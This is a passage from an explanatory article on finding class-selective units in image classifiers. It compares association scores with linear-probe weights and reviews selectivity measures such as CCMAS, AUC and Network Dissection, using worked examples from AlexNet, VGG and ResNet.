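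They also ran a simulation in which they knew the signal's true pattern. The signal appeared in two corners of a 64-channel grid, and a much stronger distractor appeared in one of those corners and one other. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 measurements each and compared each method's map with the true pattern. A logistic classifier's weights had a correlation of 0.44 with the true pattern, and the two penalised versions reached 0.65 and 0.76. All three tended to have large weights in the corner that contained only the distractor. The converted weights and the plain covariances with the label all had correlations between 0.96 and 0.99.

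Correlation, which divides each covariance by the channel's standard deviation, scored 0.87. It missed much of the signal in the shared corner because the distractor made those channels more variable. This counts against correlation as the default score for ranking units, but the simulated channels all had the same scale, and the units of an image classifier may not. Haufe and colleagues consider correlation reasonable even for brain data when a strong artefact happens to be slightly related to the condition.

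A penalty that sets most weights to zero does not necessarily remove the suppressors, because removing one can make the predictions worse, as *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) also notes. Without the brightness unit, a probe could not classify all four photographs above correctly. Methods that don't read weights can have the same problem. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) analysed permutation importance, which measures how much worse a model does after someone shuffles one of its inputs. When the suppressor was positively correlated with the informative input, permutation importance gave the suppressor some importance, whereas the pattern gave it none.

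### The same difference inside image classifiers

In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) applied the distinction to convolutional networks. They studied concept activation vectors, which are directions in a layer's activations meant to point from images without a concept to images with it. Researchers usually take the direction from a linear classifier's weights. Pahde and colleagues instead used the covariance rule's score, which is the difference between the mean activations with and without the concept.

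One test used a collection of skin images in which 1 per cent of the melanoma photographs had an added printed timestamp. Similar tests used the brightness of hand X-rays and the body parts of computer-generated birds. The same image could be produced with and without the concept, such as the timestamp, which made it possible to measure how the concept changed the activations. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, and for all three collections, the mean difference was closer to this change than the classifier's weights were. The units with the largest entries in the mean difference responded to the timestamp, while some with the largest classifier weights responded to other things. The classifier's weights were better at separating images with the concept from images without it.

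The comparison somewhat favours the mean difference, because the target was also a difference between activations with and without the concept. A second experiment doesn't have this weakness. The researchers fine-tuned the networks to stop using the timestamp, as represented by each method's direction, and then estimated how much of each network's answer still came from the timestamp. In VGG16, the share fell from 62 per cent to 26 per cent with the mean difference, but only to between 54 and 60 per cent with four kinds of classifier weights. In ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0, another convolutional network, no method lowered the share by more than about three percentage points, so the large advantage may be specific to VGG16.

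### Duplicate units

The two rankings also treat duplicate units differently. Suppose a network contains two identical copies of unit C. Neither copy affects the other's association score, so they tie for first place. A probe's predictions depend only on the copies' combined weight, which must equal 0.5. If both weights start at zero, the error-driven rule updates them equally, and each ends at 0.25.

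When researchers add a penalty on the weights, its form determines how a total weight of 0.5 is split between two copies of a unit. Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared weights, which is 0.25 if one copy has all the weight but 0.125 if they share it equally, so it divides the weight equally. Lasso penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which is 0.5 either way, so it does not favour either split when the copies are exact. If one copy is slightly noisier, lasso tends to put all the weight on the cleaner one. Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, accordingly describe lasso as suited to finding a few specialised units and ridge as suited to finding groups that work together.

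Dividing the weight among copies of a good unit can push them all far down the list. For example, a probe might give a weight of 0.3 to a highly selective unit and 0.1 to a weaker, unrelated one. If the network has ten copies of the first unit, an equal split leaves each copy with 0.03, so the weaker unit outranks them all. Near-copies seem likely in ResNet50 because of its shortcut connections. Ranking by association has the opposite fault, since it ranks every copy highly. A researcher can detect this by calculating the correlations among the top units.

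### When the rankings agree

If no two units are correlated, Σ has zeros everywhere except on its diagonal, which contains each unit's variance σⱼ². The probe's weights are then

$$w_j=\frac{\operatorname{cov}(u_j,v)}{\sigma_j^2}$$

If the variances are also equal, the weights are proportional to the covariances, so the two rankings are identical. If the variances are unequal, the rankings can still differ. Scaling up a unit's activations raises its covariance score but lowers its probe weight, because a smaller weight then makes the same contribution. Standardising every unit's activations first removes this difference, and for uncorrelated units the covariance rule, correlation and the probe then all give the same order.

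Haufe and colleagues say that brain data hardly ever meet the condition that channels be uncorrelated. Units in one layer of an image classifier probably don't meet it either, because many of them respond to the same textures and object parts.

The two methods more typically agree in part, at least in language models, where researchers have compared them directly. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) ranked the 768 units in a layer of a multilingual model by their relation to grammatical attributes such as tense and gender, using the difference in means, the weights of a linear probe, and a third method that assumes bell-shaped activations. In most cases, the mean difference and the linear probe shared more top-100 units than any other pair of methods. Fan and colleagues compared six methods and found that the best performers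 shared more than 60 per cent of their top units. Units that rank highly by both association and classifier weight are a sensible place to start, since they are less likely to be suppressors or redundant copies.

### What association misses

Ranking by association would put the brightness unit last, so keeping only the top-ranked units would discard a unit needed for perfect prediction. The linear probe still uses it, but only because another unit covaries with the label. If every unit had zero covariance with the label, c would be zero, and so would the probe's weights, Σ⁻¹c.

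Both methods miss some combinations of units that distinguish classes. Suppose exactly one of two units is active on each dog photograph, while either both or neither are active on each cat photograph, and the two cases within each class are equally common. Each unit is then active on half the dogs and half the cats, so its association score and least-squares weight are both zero. Yet the two activations together are enough to identify every animal. A classifier would need a non-linear step, such as multiplying the activations, to do this.

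Association scores also make worse classifiers. In Haufe and colleagues' example with two channels, the scores put all the weight on the first channel. The averages and variances they give imply that a threshold on that channel would misclassify about 7 per cent of measurements, compared with about 1 per cent for the best linear classifier. Duplicate units cause further errors when the scores are used as weights, because ten copies of a mediocre unit count as separate evidence and can together outweigh one good unit.

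Ranking by association loses less accuracy if the scores only choose the units and a classifier then learns new weights for them. Fan and colleagues did this with the language model BERT, predicting words' parts of speech from a limited number of units. Choosing units by mean difference gave 92 per cent accuracy with 30 units and 96 per cent with 100, while choosing by ridge weights gave 95 and 98 per cent. But 100 units chosen at random reached 92 per cent, so high accuracy is weak evidence that a ranking has found the right units. Fan and colleagues also argue that testing with a linear classifier favours rankings derived from such a classifier. Antverg and Belinkov likewise found that the mean difference usually did worse than the other two methods at classification, although the model itself seemed to rely more on the units chosen by mean difference.

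The probe is the better tool for building a detector from many units, but the association score more directly measures whether a single unit responds differently to dogs. It also doesn't require choosing a penalty.

### Training the filters with Hebbian rules

Later networks have improved on Miconi's attempt to train filters with Hebbian rules. The usual alternative is backpropagation, which sends the output's error back through every layer to adjust the weights. Nimmo and Mondragón (2025), in *Advancing the Biological Plausibility and Efficacy of Hebbian Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained three convolutional layers without labels, using a version of the BCM rule and strict competition between units, and then trained a final classifier with backpropagation. Their best network reached 75.2 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, matching the same architecture trained entirely with backpropagation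 for 20 passes through the data. The best earlier network of the same depth with strict competition, one of Miconi's, had reached 64.6 per cent. With a softer form of competition, Journé, Garcia Rodriguez and colleagues (2022), in *Hebbian Deep Learning Without Feedback*, reached 80.3 per cent, against 84.0 per cent for their own network trained with backpropagation. These are small networks, and a much deeper one trained with backpropagation has reached 99.4 per cent. On ImageNet, Journé and colleagues' method reached only 27.3 per cent. Both studies used Hebbian rules to train the filters without class labels, and the final layer then learned the classes from its errors. A Hebbian ranking instead uses the labels and leaves the filters unchanged.

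## What has been found when inner layers are searched for class-selective units?

In a December 2023 paper, Aguilar-Canto and Calvo used a Hebbian search to find the hidden units in VGG19 and ResNet50 most strongly associated with the labels "dog" and "cat". They concluded that even these units were not object detectors. The units instead seemed to encode "relevant aspects of the category", which might mean parts such as ears or snouts. This account is based on the paper's abstract, which does not give the layers, the exact learning rule or any scores.

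Researchers who searched similar networks using other criteria have reported many selective units. Their results are hard to compare because they used different images and different definitions of a class.

### Dogs against cats

Aguilar-Canto and Calvo used Dogs-vs-Cats, a set of photographs labeled only "dog" or "cat". The standard ImageNet versions of VGG19 and ResNet50 weren't trained to predict either label. ImageNet's labels are narrower, such as "husky" and "Persian cat", and roughly 120 of its 1,000 classes are dog breeds. A unit that responds to all dogs might still help the networks separate the breeds from buses and mushrooms, but they aren't directly trained to develop one. We therefore can't infer from the failure to find a dog detector whether the networks contain husky detectors.

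A larger problem is that cats are the only comparison. Suppose a unit has an activation of s whenever a certain feature is in the picture, and zero otherwise. If the feature appears in a share q_d of the dog photographs and q_c of the cat photographs, the covariance rule ranks the unit by

$$m_{\text{dog}}-m_{\text{cat}}=s\,(q_d-q_c)$$

Under this formula, a unit can score highly for dogs by responding to something that appears more often with dogs than with cats, such as grass, a lead, a collar or a pavement. For example, a unit might respond to grass with an activation of 10, and grass might appear in half the dog photographs and a tenth of the cat photographs. Its score is 10 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 4. A unit that responds to dogs' heads with an activation of 5, in nine-tenths of the dog photographs and (by mistake) a tenth of the cat photographs, gets the same score, 5 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 4.

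The comparison also misses some units that do respond to dogs. A unit that responds to any furry, four-legged carnivore with two forward-facing eyes has the same mean for dogs and cats, so its score is zero. The search discards it along with the units that respond to nothing in particular.

### Adding other animals and empty scenes

A better test would keep the dog images and add several groups of other images, each chosen to expose a different kind of false dog unit. Images of wolves and foxes would expose units that respond to snouts, parks without animals those that respond to grass, and photographs of leads those that respond to leads. The table gives invented mean activations for four units.

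| Unit | Dogs | Cats | Wolves | Empty parks | Leads alone | Dogs minus cats | Dogs minus highest other group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snout | 6 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 | **5** | 0 |
| Dog | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | **3** |
| Grass | 4 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| Lead | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −6 |

With cats as the only comparison, the snout unit ranks first and all four units look at least somewhat selective for dogs. With the other groups included, only the dog unit responds more to dogs than to any other group. It is important to keep the groups separate because pooling can hide a unit's failure on one of them. If the four comparison groups were pooled in equal numbers, the average response would be 1.75 for the snout unit and 0.75 for the dog unit, and both would have a difference of 4.25. The snout unit's low responses to cats, parks and leads would offset its complete failure to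 distinguish dogs from wolves.

The dog images need to vary too, because a grass unit should stop responding when the dog is on a sofa, whereas a dog unit shouldn't. Whether to include wolves among the negatives depends on the question, since a unit that responds equally to dogs and wolves could be a good detector of canines.

A unit that activates for most images of a concept can also activate for most other images. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) examined 64 units in a fully connected layer of a scene classifier and gave each a proposed label, such as "snowy mountain". It then tested the labels on images from Google and confirmed the 32 for which at least 80 per cent of images of the concept activated the unit. The unit for "field" activated for 94 per cent of field images, but also for 75 per cent of other images. The unit for "dish rack"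 is arguably more selective, since it activated for 81 per cent of dish rack images and only 31 per cent of others. For 29 of the 32 units, activations were significantly stronger for the concept than for other images, but a statistically significant difference can still leave a great deal of overlap.

### Counting classes among the top images

Rafegas and colleagues started from the units instead of from a chosen class. In work first posted in 2017, they studied VGG-M, an ImageNet classifier with five convolutional layers. For each unit they collected the 100 images that activated it most and counted the ImageNet classes among them. Their class selectivity index is

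$$\gamma=\frac{N-M}{N-1}$$

where N is the number of images, here 100, and M is the number of classes they come from. If all 100 images show ladybugs, M is 1 and the index is 1. If every image comes from a different class, the index is 0. (The general version can ignore classes that contribute little activation, but in their experiments Rafegas and colleagues counted every class.) As a baseline, 100 images drawn at random from 1,000 equally common classes would come from about 95 of them, which gives an index of only 0.05.

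The index avoids the two-class problem because the top 100 images can come from any of ImageNet's classes. A unit that responds to grass would have images of cows, golf balls and lawnmowers in its top 100, so it would score poorly.

However, a unit that responded equally to every dog and to nothing else would also score poorly. Its top 100 images would be spread over about 68 of the 120 or so breeds, giving it an index of about 0.32. The same unit would do very well in a search for units that separate dogs from cats. Rafegas and colleagues did look for units that serve broader concepts, by displaying the labels of the top images with their parent categories, but the index doesn't take those categories into account.

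Gale and colleagues' objection to evidence from top images applies here too. ImageNet has around 1,200 training photographs per class, so even if all of a unit's top 100 images show ladybugs, they are evidence of a strong response to only about a twelfth of the class.

### From breeds to mammals and animals

Wang, Lee and Qi (2022), in *HINT*, asked whether networks that learn only narrow labels develop units for broader categories. They took the categories from WordNet, a database that arranges words from specific to general, so that a husky is a canine, a carnivore, a mammal, a vertebrate and an animal. Their method has three steps:

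1. For each image, find the positions in a layer's activation maps that most affect the network's output for the category.
2. Train a linear classifier to tell these positions from those belonging to every other category and to the background.
3. Score each unit by how much the classifier's output changes, on average, when the unit joins a random group of other units. This average is called a Shapley value, after a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players.

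Researchers listed the ten highest-scoring units for each category in one of the last convolutional layers of VGG19. Unit 445 contributed most to "animal", "vertebrate", "mammal" and "carnivore", and was also on the list for "canine". Other units contributed to more than one category at the same level, such as units 322 and 347, which contributed to both "reptile" and "bird". Unit 199 contributed to both "bird" and "car". This fits with where the bird classifier responded, which was on the bodies of birds and the wheels of cars.

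If unit 445 responds to carnivores in general, it would score low in Aguilar-Canto and Calvo's contrast between dogs and cats. If the negatives were mostly plants, vehicles and furniture, it might instead rank near the top for "dog", and a researcher could mistake it for a dog unit. Both rankings would reflect the unit's activations accurately, but the first would measure how well it separates dogs from cats, and the second how well it separates dogs from mostly non-animal classes.

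The scores in *HINT* are closer to a probe's weights than to association scores. Wang and colleagues chose Shapley values partly because a unit that is useless alone can still score highly if it helps other units, so suppressors such as the brightness unit in the previous section can receive high scores. The formula also takes the absolute value of the change, so a unit that consistently lowers the classifier's confidence in "bird" scores as highly as one that raises it by the same amount. A high score for "mammal" therefore doesn't establish that a unit is more active for mammals.

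Wang and colleagues checked the rankings by using the units to locate objects. They trained a classifier on the top-ranked units alone, drew a box around the region it picked out, and counted a success if the overlap between this box and the true one was more than 50 per cent of their combined area. On photographs of 200 kinds of bird, the success rate was 66.6 per cent with the top 10 per cent of units in a layer of VGG16, about 51 of 512, and 64.8 per cent with 80 per cent of the units. In ResNet50, the rate rose from 60.2 per cent to 80.2 per cent as the share of units went from 10 to 80 per cent. Wang and colleagues conclude that a few units in VGG16 are responsible for recognising animals, while most units in the ResNet50 layer contribute. This is reasonable, although the 51 units could locate birds well together even if none of them is a bird detector on its own.

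### Selectivity increases with depth

Most searches find more class-selective units in the later layers. In VGG-M, Rafegas and colleagues found almost none in the first two layers, except the digital-clock unit in the second. In the third layer, about 5 per cent of the units were quite selective. In the fifth, more than half had an index above 0.6, meaning that their top 100 images came from about 40 classes or fewer, and 20 per cent of the units had top images from fewer than 20 classes. Colour selectivity fell with depth, from 40 per cent of the units in the first layer to about 20 per cent in the deeper ones.

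One reason is that deeper units take input from larger patches of the image. In VGG-M, the patch grows from 7 × 7 pixels in the first layer, enough for an edge or a spot of colour, to 139 × 139 in the fifth, which can hold a whole ladybug or a dog's face.

Units that match parts of objects seem to appear slightly earlier in the network than units that match whole objects. Bau and colleagues matched units in their scene classifier to objects, parts, materials and colours. In the first convolutional layer of the last block, the units matched 28 kinds of object and 25 kinds of part. Two layers later, at the end of the block, they matched 51 kinds of object and 22 kinds of part. If the same is true of VGG19, the depth of Aguilar-Canto and Calvo's top-ranked units would matter a good deal, because a search that stopped a few layers early could find units for "aspects of the category", while a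 deeper search would find more units for whole objects.

Wang and colleagues measured the same trend for a whole category. They trained their "mammal" classifier at five depths of VGG19 and scored it by F1, a number from 0 to 1 that is high only if the classifier finds most of the mammals and produces few false alarms. The score was 0.04 and 0.11 at two layers in the third of the network's five blocks, 0.46 and 0.66 in the fourth, and around 0.8 in the fifth. Because the classifier uses many units together, the scores show that information about mammals becomes easier to extract in deeper layers, not that single units become selective for mammals.

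In *Representation of categories in filters of deep neural networks*, Malakhova (2018) passed 300 images from four categories through VGG16: dogs, cars, human faces, and objects or clouds that look like faces. For each unit, she took the maximum activation on every image, rescaled these values to between 0 and 1, and divided the total for one category by the total for all the images. Units for cars and for face-like objects were common even in the lower layers. Dog units outnumbered face units, as she expected, because ImageNet has many classes of dog and none for people. Most of the face units were in the fully connected layers, but the last convolutional blocks also had a fair number.

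The reliability of these counts is doubtful. With four categories of equal size, a unit that responds equally to everything would score about 0.25 for each, yet Malakhova counted a unit as selective if its score was above 0.01. Unless the calculation included a step that the formula leaves out, nearly every unit should have counted as selective for nearly every category. The score also depends on category size, although Malakhova states that the sizes needn't be equal.

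Malakhova suggests that car units appear early because photographs of cars have distinctive image statistics, such as typical colours or edges. A unit could then separate cars from dogs without anything like the concept of a car. *Characteristics of the emergence of category selectivity in convolutional neural networks*, a conference abstract, describes an experiment that removed such differences between the categories. Two CNNs still classified 92 to 98 per cent of the images correctly, and representations selective for category formed towards the final layers, after those selective for shape. Animals were a partial exception, since selectivity for them emerged in early layers and remained stable. These results make it less likely that the general trend with depth comes only from colour and texture. They also give some reason to check the early layers for animal categories.

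### Newer vision models

Since about 2020, many vision models have been transformers, which cut an image into patches and let every patch exchange information with every other from the first layer on. The counterpart of a unit in these models is one channel of an inner fully connected layer, and each channel has one activation per patch. Because even the first layer can use information from the whole image, simple features don't obviously need to come first.

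*From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) labelled the units in four transformers trained in different ways. It used CLIP-Dissect, an existing method that takes the images with a unit's highest activations and labels the unit with the best-fitting word from a list of 20,000. In the first layer most of the labels were colours, and in one model 19 units had the label "green". Textures and materials were common in the early and middle layers, and objects, animals and plants in the late ones. The number of different labels per layer roughly doubled from the early layers to the late ones. ResNet50 showed much the same progression.

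The study doesn't show whether deeper layers contain more units with a clear meaning, because Dorszewski and colleagues kept only the units whose labels fitted better than the average for their layer. That rule left a similar number in every layer, a little over 300 of 768. The labels are also based only on the top images, like Rafegas and colleagues' index.

Their results suggest that further training changes what a search finds. After they trained three of the transformers to recognise either 200 bird species or eight types of blood cell, the late layers had fewer distinct labels. In the blood-cell models, labels for colours and textures became more common, and labels for objects and organisms became less common. A network retrained to tell dogs from cats might therefore have different top-ranked units from its ImageNet version.

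Another kind of search looks for units that affect the classifier's output. *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (2025) traced chains of influential units from layer to layer and counted how often each unit appeared in the chains for images of one class. At most layers, a few units appeared far more often than the rest. This indicates that the model tends to use the same units for images of the same class, though those units could also recur for many other classes.

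The largest recent search covers vision models with up to 5 billion parameters. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) looked for "Rosetta Neurons", units with similar activations in separately trained models. They ran 50,000 images through two models and correlated every unit in one with every unit in the other. Two units matched if each had its highest correlation with the other. Untrained networks produced few matches, and the number didn't grow systematically with network size, so the matches come mostly from training.

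In trained models, the number of matched units grew roughly as the total number of units raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. At a power of 0.6, a model with ten times as many units has about four times as many matched ones, so their share falls to about 40 per cent of what it was. To judge selectivity, Dravid and colleagues showed each unit's top 20 images to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and asked whether they reflected a single coherent visual feature. In OpenCLIP, a family of CLIP models, the share of units that passed rose with model size among matched units and fell among the others. An average over all units would therefore miss the growing group of selective ones. The test again relied on top images, and a unit could pass by responding to a feature that isn't a class, such as "red and round".

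Dravid and colleagues ran a stricter test on units from a language model, using text instead of photographs. They chose two units that were active on JavaScript code, one matched across models and one unmatched. They used each unit to pick JavaScript out of a collection that also contained other programming languages, which are much harder to tell apart from JavaScript than ordinary prose is. The matched unit had an F1 score of 0.98. The unmatched unit scored 0.09, barely better than the 0.06 from picking at random, apparently because it also responded to web programming and related languages.

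## How selective are the top-ranked units?

The top-ranked unit for dogs may be only weakly associated with them, because the ranking just compares units with each other. To judge how selective the unit is, the researcher has to compare its activations on all the dog images with its activations on all the other images and measure how much the two groups overlap. Common measures of selectivity often give different results for the same unit.

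### Six measures

Zhou and colleagues' workers named a theme for each unit's top 60 images, and the share of those images that fitted the theme measures the unit's precision. About 60 per cent of the units in each layer had a precision above 75 per cent, though many themes were colours or textures rather than objects. If the images already have class labels, a researcher can calculate the class's share of the 60 without using workers.

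CCMAS (class-conditional mean activation selectivity) compares the unit's mean activation in the class, m₁, with its mean outside the class, m₀:

$$\text{CCMAS}=\frac{m_1-m_0}{m_1+m_0}$$

Other measures depend on a threshold that separates high activations from low ones. Let r be the share of the class's images above the threshold (the recall) and f the share of other images above it. Specificity is 1 − f, so

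$$\text{informedness}=r+(1-f)-1=r-f$$

Researchers usually report informedness at the threshold where it is largest. Recall at perfect precision is the value of r at the lowest threshold where f is zero. This recall equals 1 only for a unit that passes the strict localist test.

The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, doesn't require a choice of threshold. The curve plots r against f as the threshold falls from the highest activation to the lowest. The area beneath it is the probability that a random image from the class activates the unit more than a random image from outside, with a tie counting as half:

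$$\text{AUC}=P(u_{\text{in}}>u_{\text{out}})+\tfrac12P(u_{\text{in}}=u_{\text{out}})$$

The overlap score, or intersection over union (IoU), compares the set of places where the unit is active, A, with the set where the concept is present, C:

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{|A\cap C|}{|A\cup C|}$$

The next table shows all six measures for the four invented units from the Hebbian example. Because there are only eight photographs, precision uses just the one that activates each unit most, with ties counted in proportion. Overlap here compares whole photographs, using the threshold that gives the highest score.

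| Unit | Precision | CCMAS | Recall at perfect precision | Informedness | AUC | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.25 |

Unit D, which topped the covariance ranking, has perfect precision and a perfect CCMAS, but it responds to only one dog in four. Its CCMAS is higher than that of B, which separates the dogs from the cats without error. A unit can also separate the classes without error and have a low CCMAS. For example, a unit with an activation of 0.9 on every dog and 0.8 on everything else would have a CCMAS of only 0.06.

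A unit that is always on gets an overlap score equal to the class's share of the images. Unit A, for example, is active on all eight photographs, half of which show dogs, so it scores 0.5, higher than D. A score of 0.5 is therefore worthless as evidence of selectivity when half the images show dogs, but it is strong evidence when only one in a thousand does.

### Network Dissection

The overlap score became popular through *Network Dissection* (2017), which compares regions of images rather than whole images. It relies on Broden, a collection of about 60,000 images in which people have marked, pixel by pixel, where each of more than a thousand concepts appears. The procedure for one unit is as follows:

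1. Record the unit's activation map on every image in Broden.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5 per cent of the activations exceed, counting every position in every map.
3. Stretch each map to the size of its image and mark the region above the threshold.
4. For each concept, add up the overlap between these regions and the marked pixels across the whole collection, and divide by the total area that either covers.
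5. Call the unit a detector for the concept if the score exceeds 0.04.

The IoU threshold of 0.04 is low. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so a unit at the threshold has an F1 of 0.077. For example, a "bus detector" at this threshold might have about 8 per cent of its active area on buses and cover about 8 per cent of the buses' area.

Still, a selective unit can get a low score. The threshold fixes the unit's active area at about 0.5 per cent of all pixels, so if a concept covers 5 per cent of them, the overlap can't exceed 0.1. A map of 14 × 14 positions is also too coarse to trace the outline of a bus, and a unit that responds only to the windscreen would score lower because it misses the rest of the bus. *Network Dissection* notes that a unit also scores poorly if it matches a concept that Broden doesn't include.

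### Monarch butterflies in AlexNet

Gale and colleagues (2020) applied several selectivity measures to the same units in AlexNet. They ran ImageNet's training photographs through the network and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly, which should, if anything, make the units look more selective. They examined 233 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer (conv5) and random samples of 2,738 units from fc6 and 2,239 from fc7, the two fully connected layers that follow. None of these units was localist for any class.

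These units looked far more selective by some measures than by others. In fc7, 1,487 units, two-thirds of the sample, had a CCMAS above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. The highest recall at perfect precision was just 0.08, for unit 255 of fc7, which had a precision of 0.97 and a CCMAS of 0.90. At least one image of something else activated this unit more strongly than 92 per cent of the Monarch butterfly images did.

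Martin (2021), in *Selectivity in Neural Networks*, likewise found that common measures score units near the top or the bottom of the scale. In AlexNet, most fc7 units would count as highly selective under CCMAS, but none would count as selective under recall at perfect precision.

CCMAS had other problems. The hidden unit with the highest score, 0.94, had only 11 images of its class among its top 100. Many units also scored almost as highly for a second class. Unit 0 of fc7 had a CCMAS of 0.81 for both maypoles and chainsaws, while the most common class among its top images was the orangutan. Many of these units have an activation of zero on most images, so m₀ is small and any class with a moderate mean activation gets a high score.

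Gale and colleagues' main example was unit 1199 of fc6, the Monarch unit with the overlapping jitterplot. Of its top 60 images, 59 were Monarchs. That is a precision of 0.98, well above Zhou and colleagues' cutoff, but a recall of only 5 per cent. The unit's CCMAS was 0.92, and its informedness at the best threshold was 0.82.

Their version of precision was stricter in one respect than the original, in which a worker could choose any theme. They counted only the images from the most common ImageNet class among the top 60. A unit for dogs in general would therefore score poorly, as it would on Rafegas and colleagues' index. This doesn't affect the Monarch units, but it might explain some low scores elsewhere.

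### Bus units in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet

AlexNet is an early network, so Gale and colleagues also checked units that *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) had identified as bus detectors. Seven came from a VGG-16 trained on scenes. The other 42 came from two versions of GoogLeNet, another convolutional classifier. One version was trained on scenes and the other on ImageNet. The test set had 100 photographs from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Three of those classes are buses (school buses, trolleybuses and minibuses), so 300 of the 100,000 photographs were of buses.

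All 49 units were active on at least 93 per cent of the buses, and each had a higher mean activation on buses than on other images. But the units were also active on 22 to 97 per cent of the other images, and none had a precision above 0.58 over its top 100 images. The unit with the highest overlap score in the ImageNet version of GoogLeNet had no buses in its top 100.

These are poor results for a detector, but far better than chance. Buses made up 0.3 per cent of the test set, so a unit with a precision of 0.58 had almost 200 times as many buses in its top 100 images as a random unit would. Gale and colleagues conclude that units like these respond to features that are more common in one class than in others.

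### What the 99 per cent measures

The most damaging number in Gale and colleagues' paper is a "false alarm rate" above 99 per cent for the Monarch units. They use the term for the share of images above the threshold that aren't Monarchs, which is 1 minus precision and depends heavily on how rare Monarchs are. In signal detection, a false alarm rate is normally f, the share of non-members above the threshold. A unit with f above 99 per cent would respond to nearly everything.

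Informedness is r − f, where r is the fraction of images in the class that exceed a unit's threshold and f is the fraction of other images that do. Since r can't exceed 1, a score of 0.82 means that f is at most 0.18. The best unit by this measure, number 3290, scored 0.91 for Monarchs, so at least 91 per cent of Monarch images and at most 9 per cent of other images exceeded its threshold.

For unit 1199, we can calculate the shares directly if we count any activation above zero as a response:

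- 72 of the 1,241 Monarchs had an activation of zero, so 1,169 were active and r = 1,169 / 1,241 = 94.2 per cent.
- 596,734 of all 721,536 images had an activation of zero, so 124,802 were active.
- Subtracting the Monarchs leaves 123,633 active images out of 720,295 others, so f = 17.2 per cent.
- Precision is 1,169 / 124,802 = 0.9 per cent, so 99.1 per cent of the active images aren't Monarchs.

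The unit therefore responds to 94 per cent of Monarchs and 17 per cent of other images, yet more than 99 per cent of its responses are to other images. There are 580 other images for each Monarch, so responding to even a modest fraction f of them produces many false alarms.

The published figures are slightly inconsistent. With 1,241 Monarchs in the set, an informedness of 0.91 implies that at most about 98 per cent of the images above the threshold are false alarms, but the published figure is more than 99 per cent. The discrepancy is too small to affect the argument.

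### The same unit in a balanced test

If a class makes up a share π of the images, precision follows from r and f:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}$$

Here is what unit 1199's r and f would give for classes of different sizes.

| Share of images in the class | Precision |
|---|---|
| 0.17 per cent (Monarchs in Gale and colleagues' set) | 0.9 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 5 per cent |
| 12 per cent (roughly the share of dog breeds among ImageNet's classes) | 43 per cent |
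| 50 per cent | 85 per cent |

The unit behaves the same way in every row, but precision rises from under 1 per cent to 85 per cent because the mixture of images changes.

This matters for Aguilar-Canto and Calvo's search, which used photographs of dogs and cats. Suppose the set contains equal numbers of each, and a dog unit responds to 94 per cent of the dogs and 17 per cent of the cats. Its precision is 85 per cent, and a threshold at zero classifies 88.5 per cent of the photographs correctly. Across all of ImageNet, more than half of the unit's responses would be false alarms at the same rates.

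A two-class set is therefore a lenient test of precision. If the top-ranked units have low precision even on two classes, that is stronger evidence against dog detectors than a similar precision on ImageNet would be. Failing only the strict localist test would be much less surprising, because a unit fails that test if a single cat activates it more than a single dog does. The calculation also assumes that f is the same for cats as for other images. Cats look more like dogs than buses do, so a real dog unit might respond to far more than 17 per cent of cats.

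*Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler, 2024) studied 64 units in the last hidden layer of a scene classifier. The unit labelled "buffet" exceeded 20 per cent of its maximum activation on 12.4 per cent of images without a buffet. This is the false-positive rate, f, but Dalal and colleagues treat it as an approximate upper limit on the share of detections that are wrong, which is 1 minus precision. If one image in a hundred shows a buffet, and the unit responds to every one of them, about 92 per cent of its detections are wrong.

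Their data show that a higher threshold can greatly reduce false alarms. With the threshold at zero, one of their "skyscraper" units responded to 99 per cent of skyscrapers and 55 per cent of other images. At 40 per cent of its maximum activation, it responded to only 1 per cent of the other images. The higher threshold may also lower recall, but they report the share of skyscrapers detected only at zero. False alarms also varied between image collections. At 40 per cent of its maximum, the "cross walk" unit responded to 1.5 per cent of non-matching images from Google but 9.8 per cent of those from ADE20K, a set of annotated scenes.

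### The case for a looser use of "object detector"

Almost any detector has low precision when the class is rare. If one image in a thousand belongs to the class, a unit that responds to all of those images and to only 1 per cent of the others has a precision of 9 per cent. To reach 50 per cent, it would have to respond to only 0.1 per cent of the others. A single unit that selective would be useful to engineers, but it seems a lot to expect of an inner layer, whose output the network processes further.

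Unit 1199 meets Gale and colleagues' moderate standard if we compare hits and false alarms as rates (94 per cent against 17 per cent), but at that threshold it fails if we compare them as counts (1,169 against 123,633). A higher threshold might catch just over half of the Monarchs with fewer false alarms, but none of the reported measures covers this case.

Low recall may also reflect a label that is too broad. Zhou and colleagues found six lamp units in their scene classifier, each responding to a particular type of lamp, and nine units for people at different sizes or doing different things. Even a unit that reliably detected its own type would miss most of the lamps or people in a test set.

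They also tested units beyond the top 60 images. They ran the scene classifier on 8,220 photographs in which people had outlined the objects, and measured how well the active regions of individual units matched those outlines. They report that many units did very well, although the network had learned only from scene labels. But 115 of the layer's 256 units didn't appear to detect objects.

I think the looser usage is defensible — but it should come with numbers.

 

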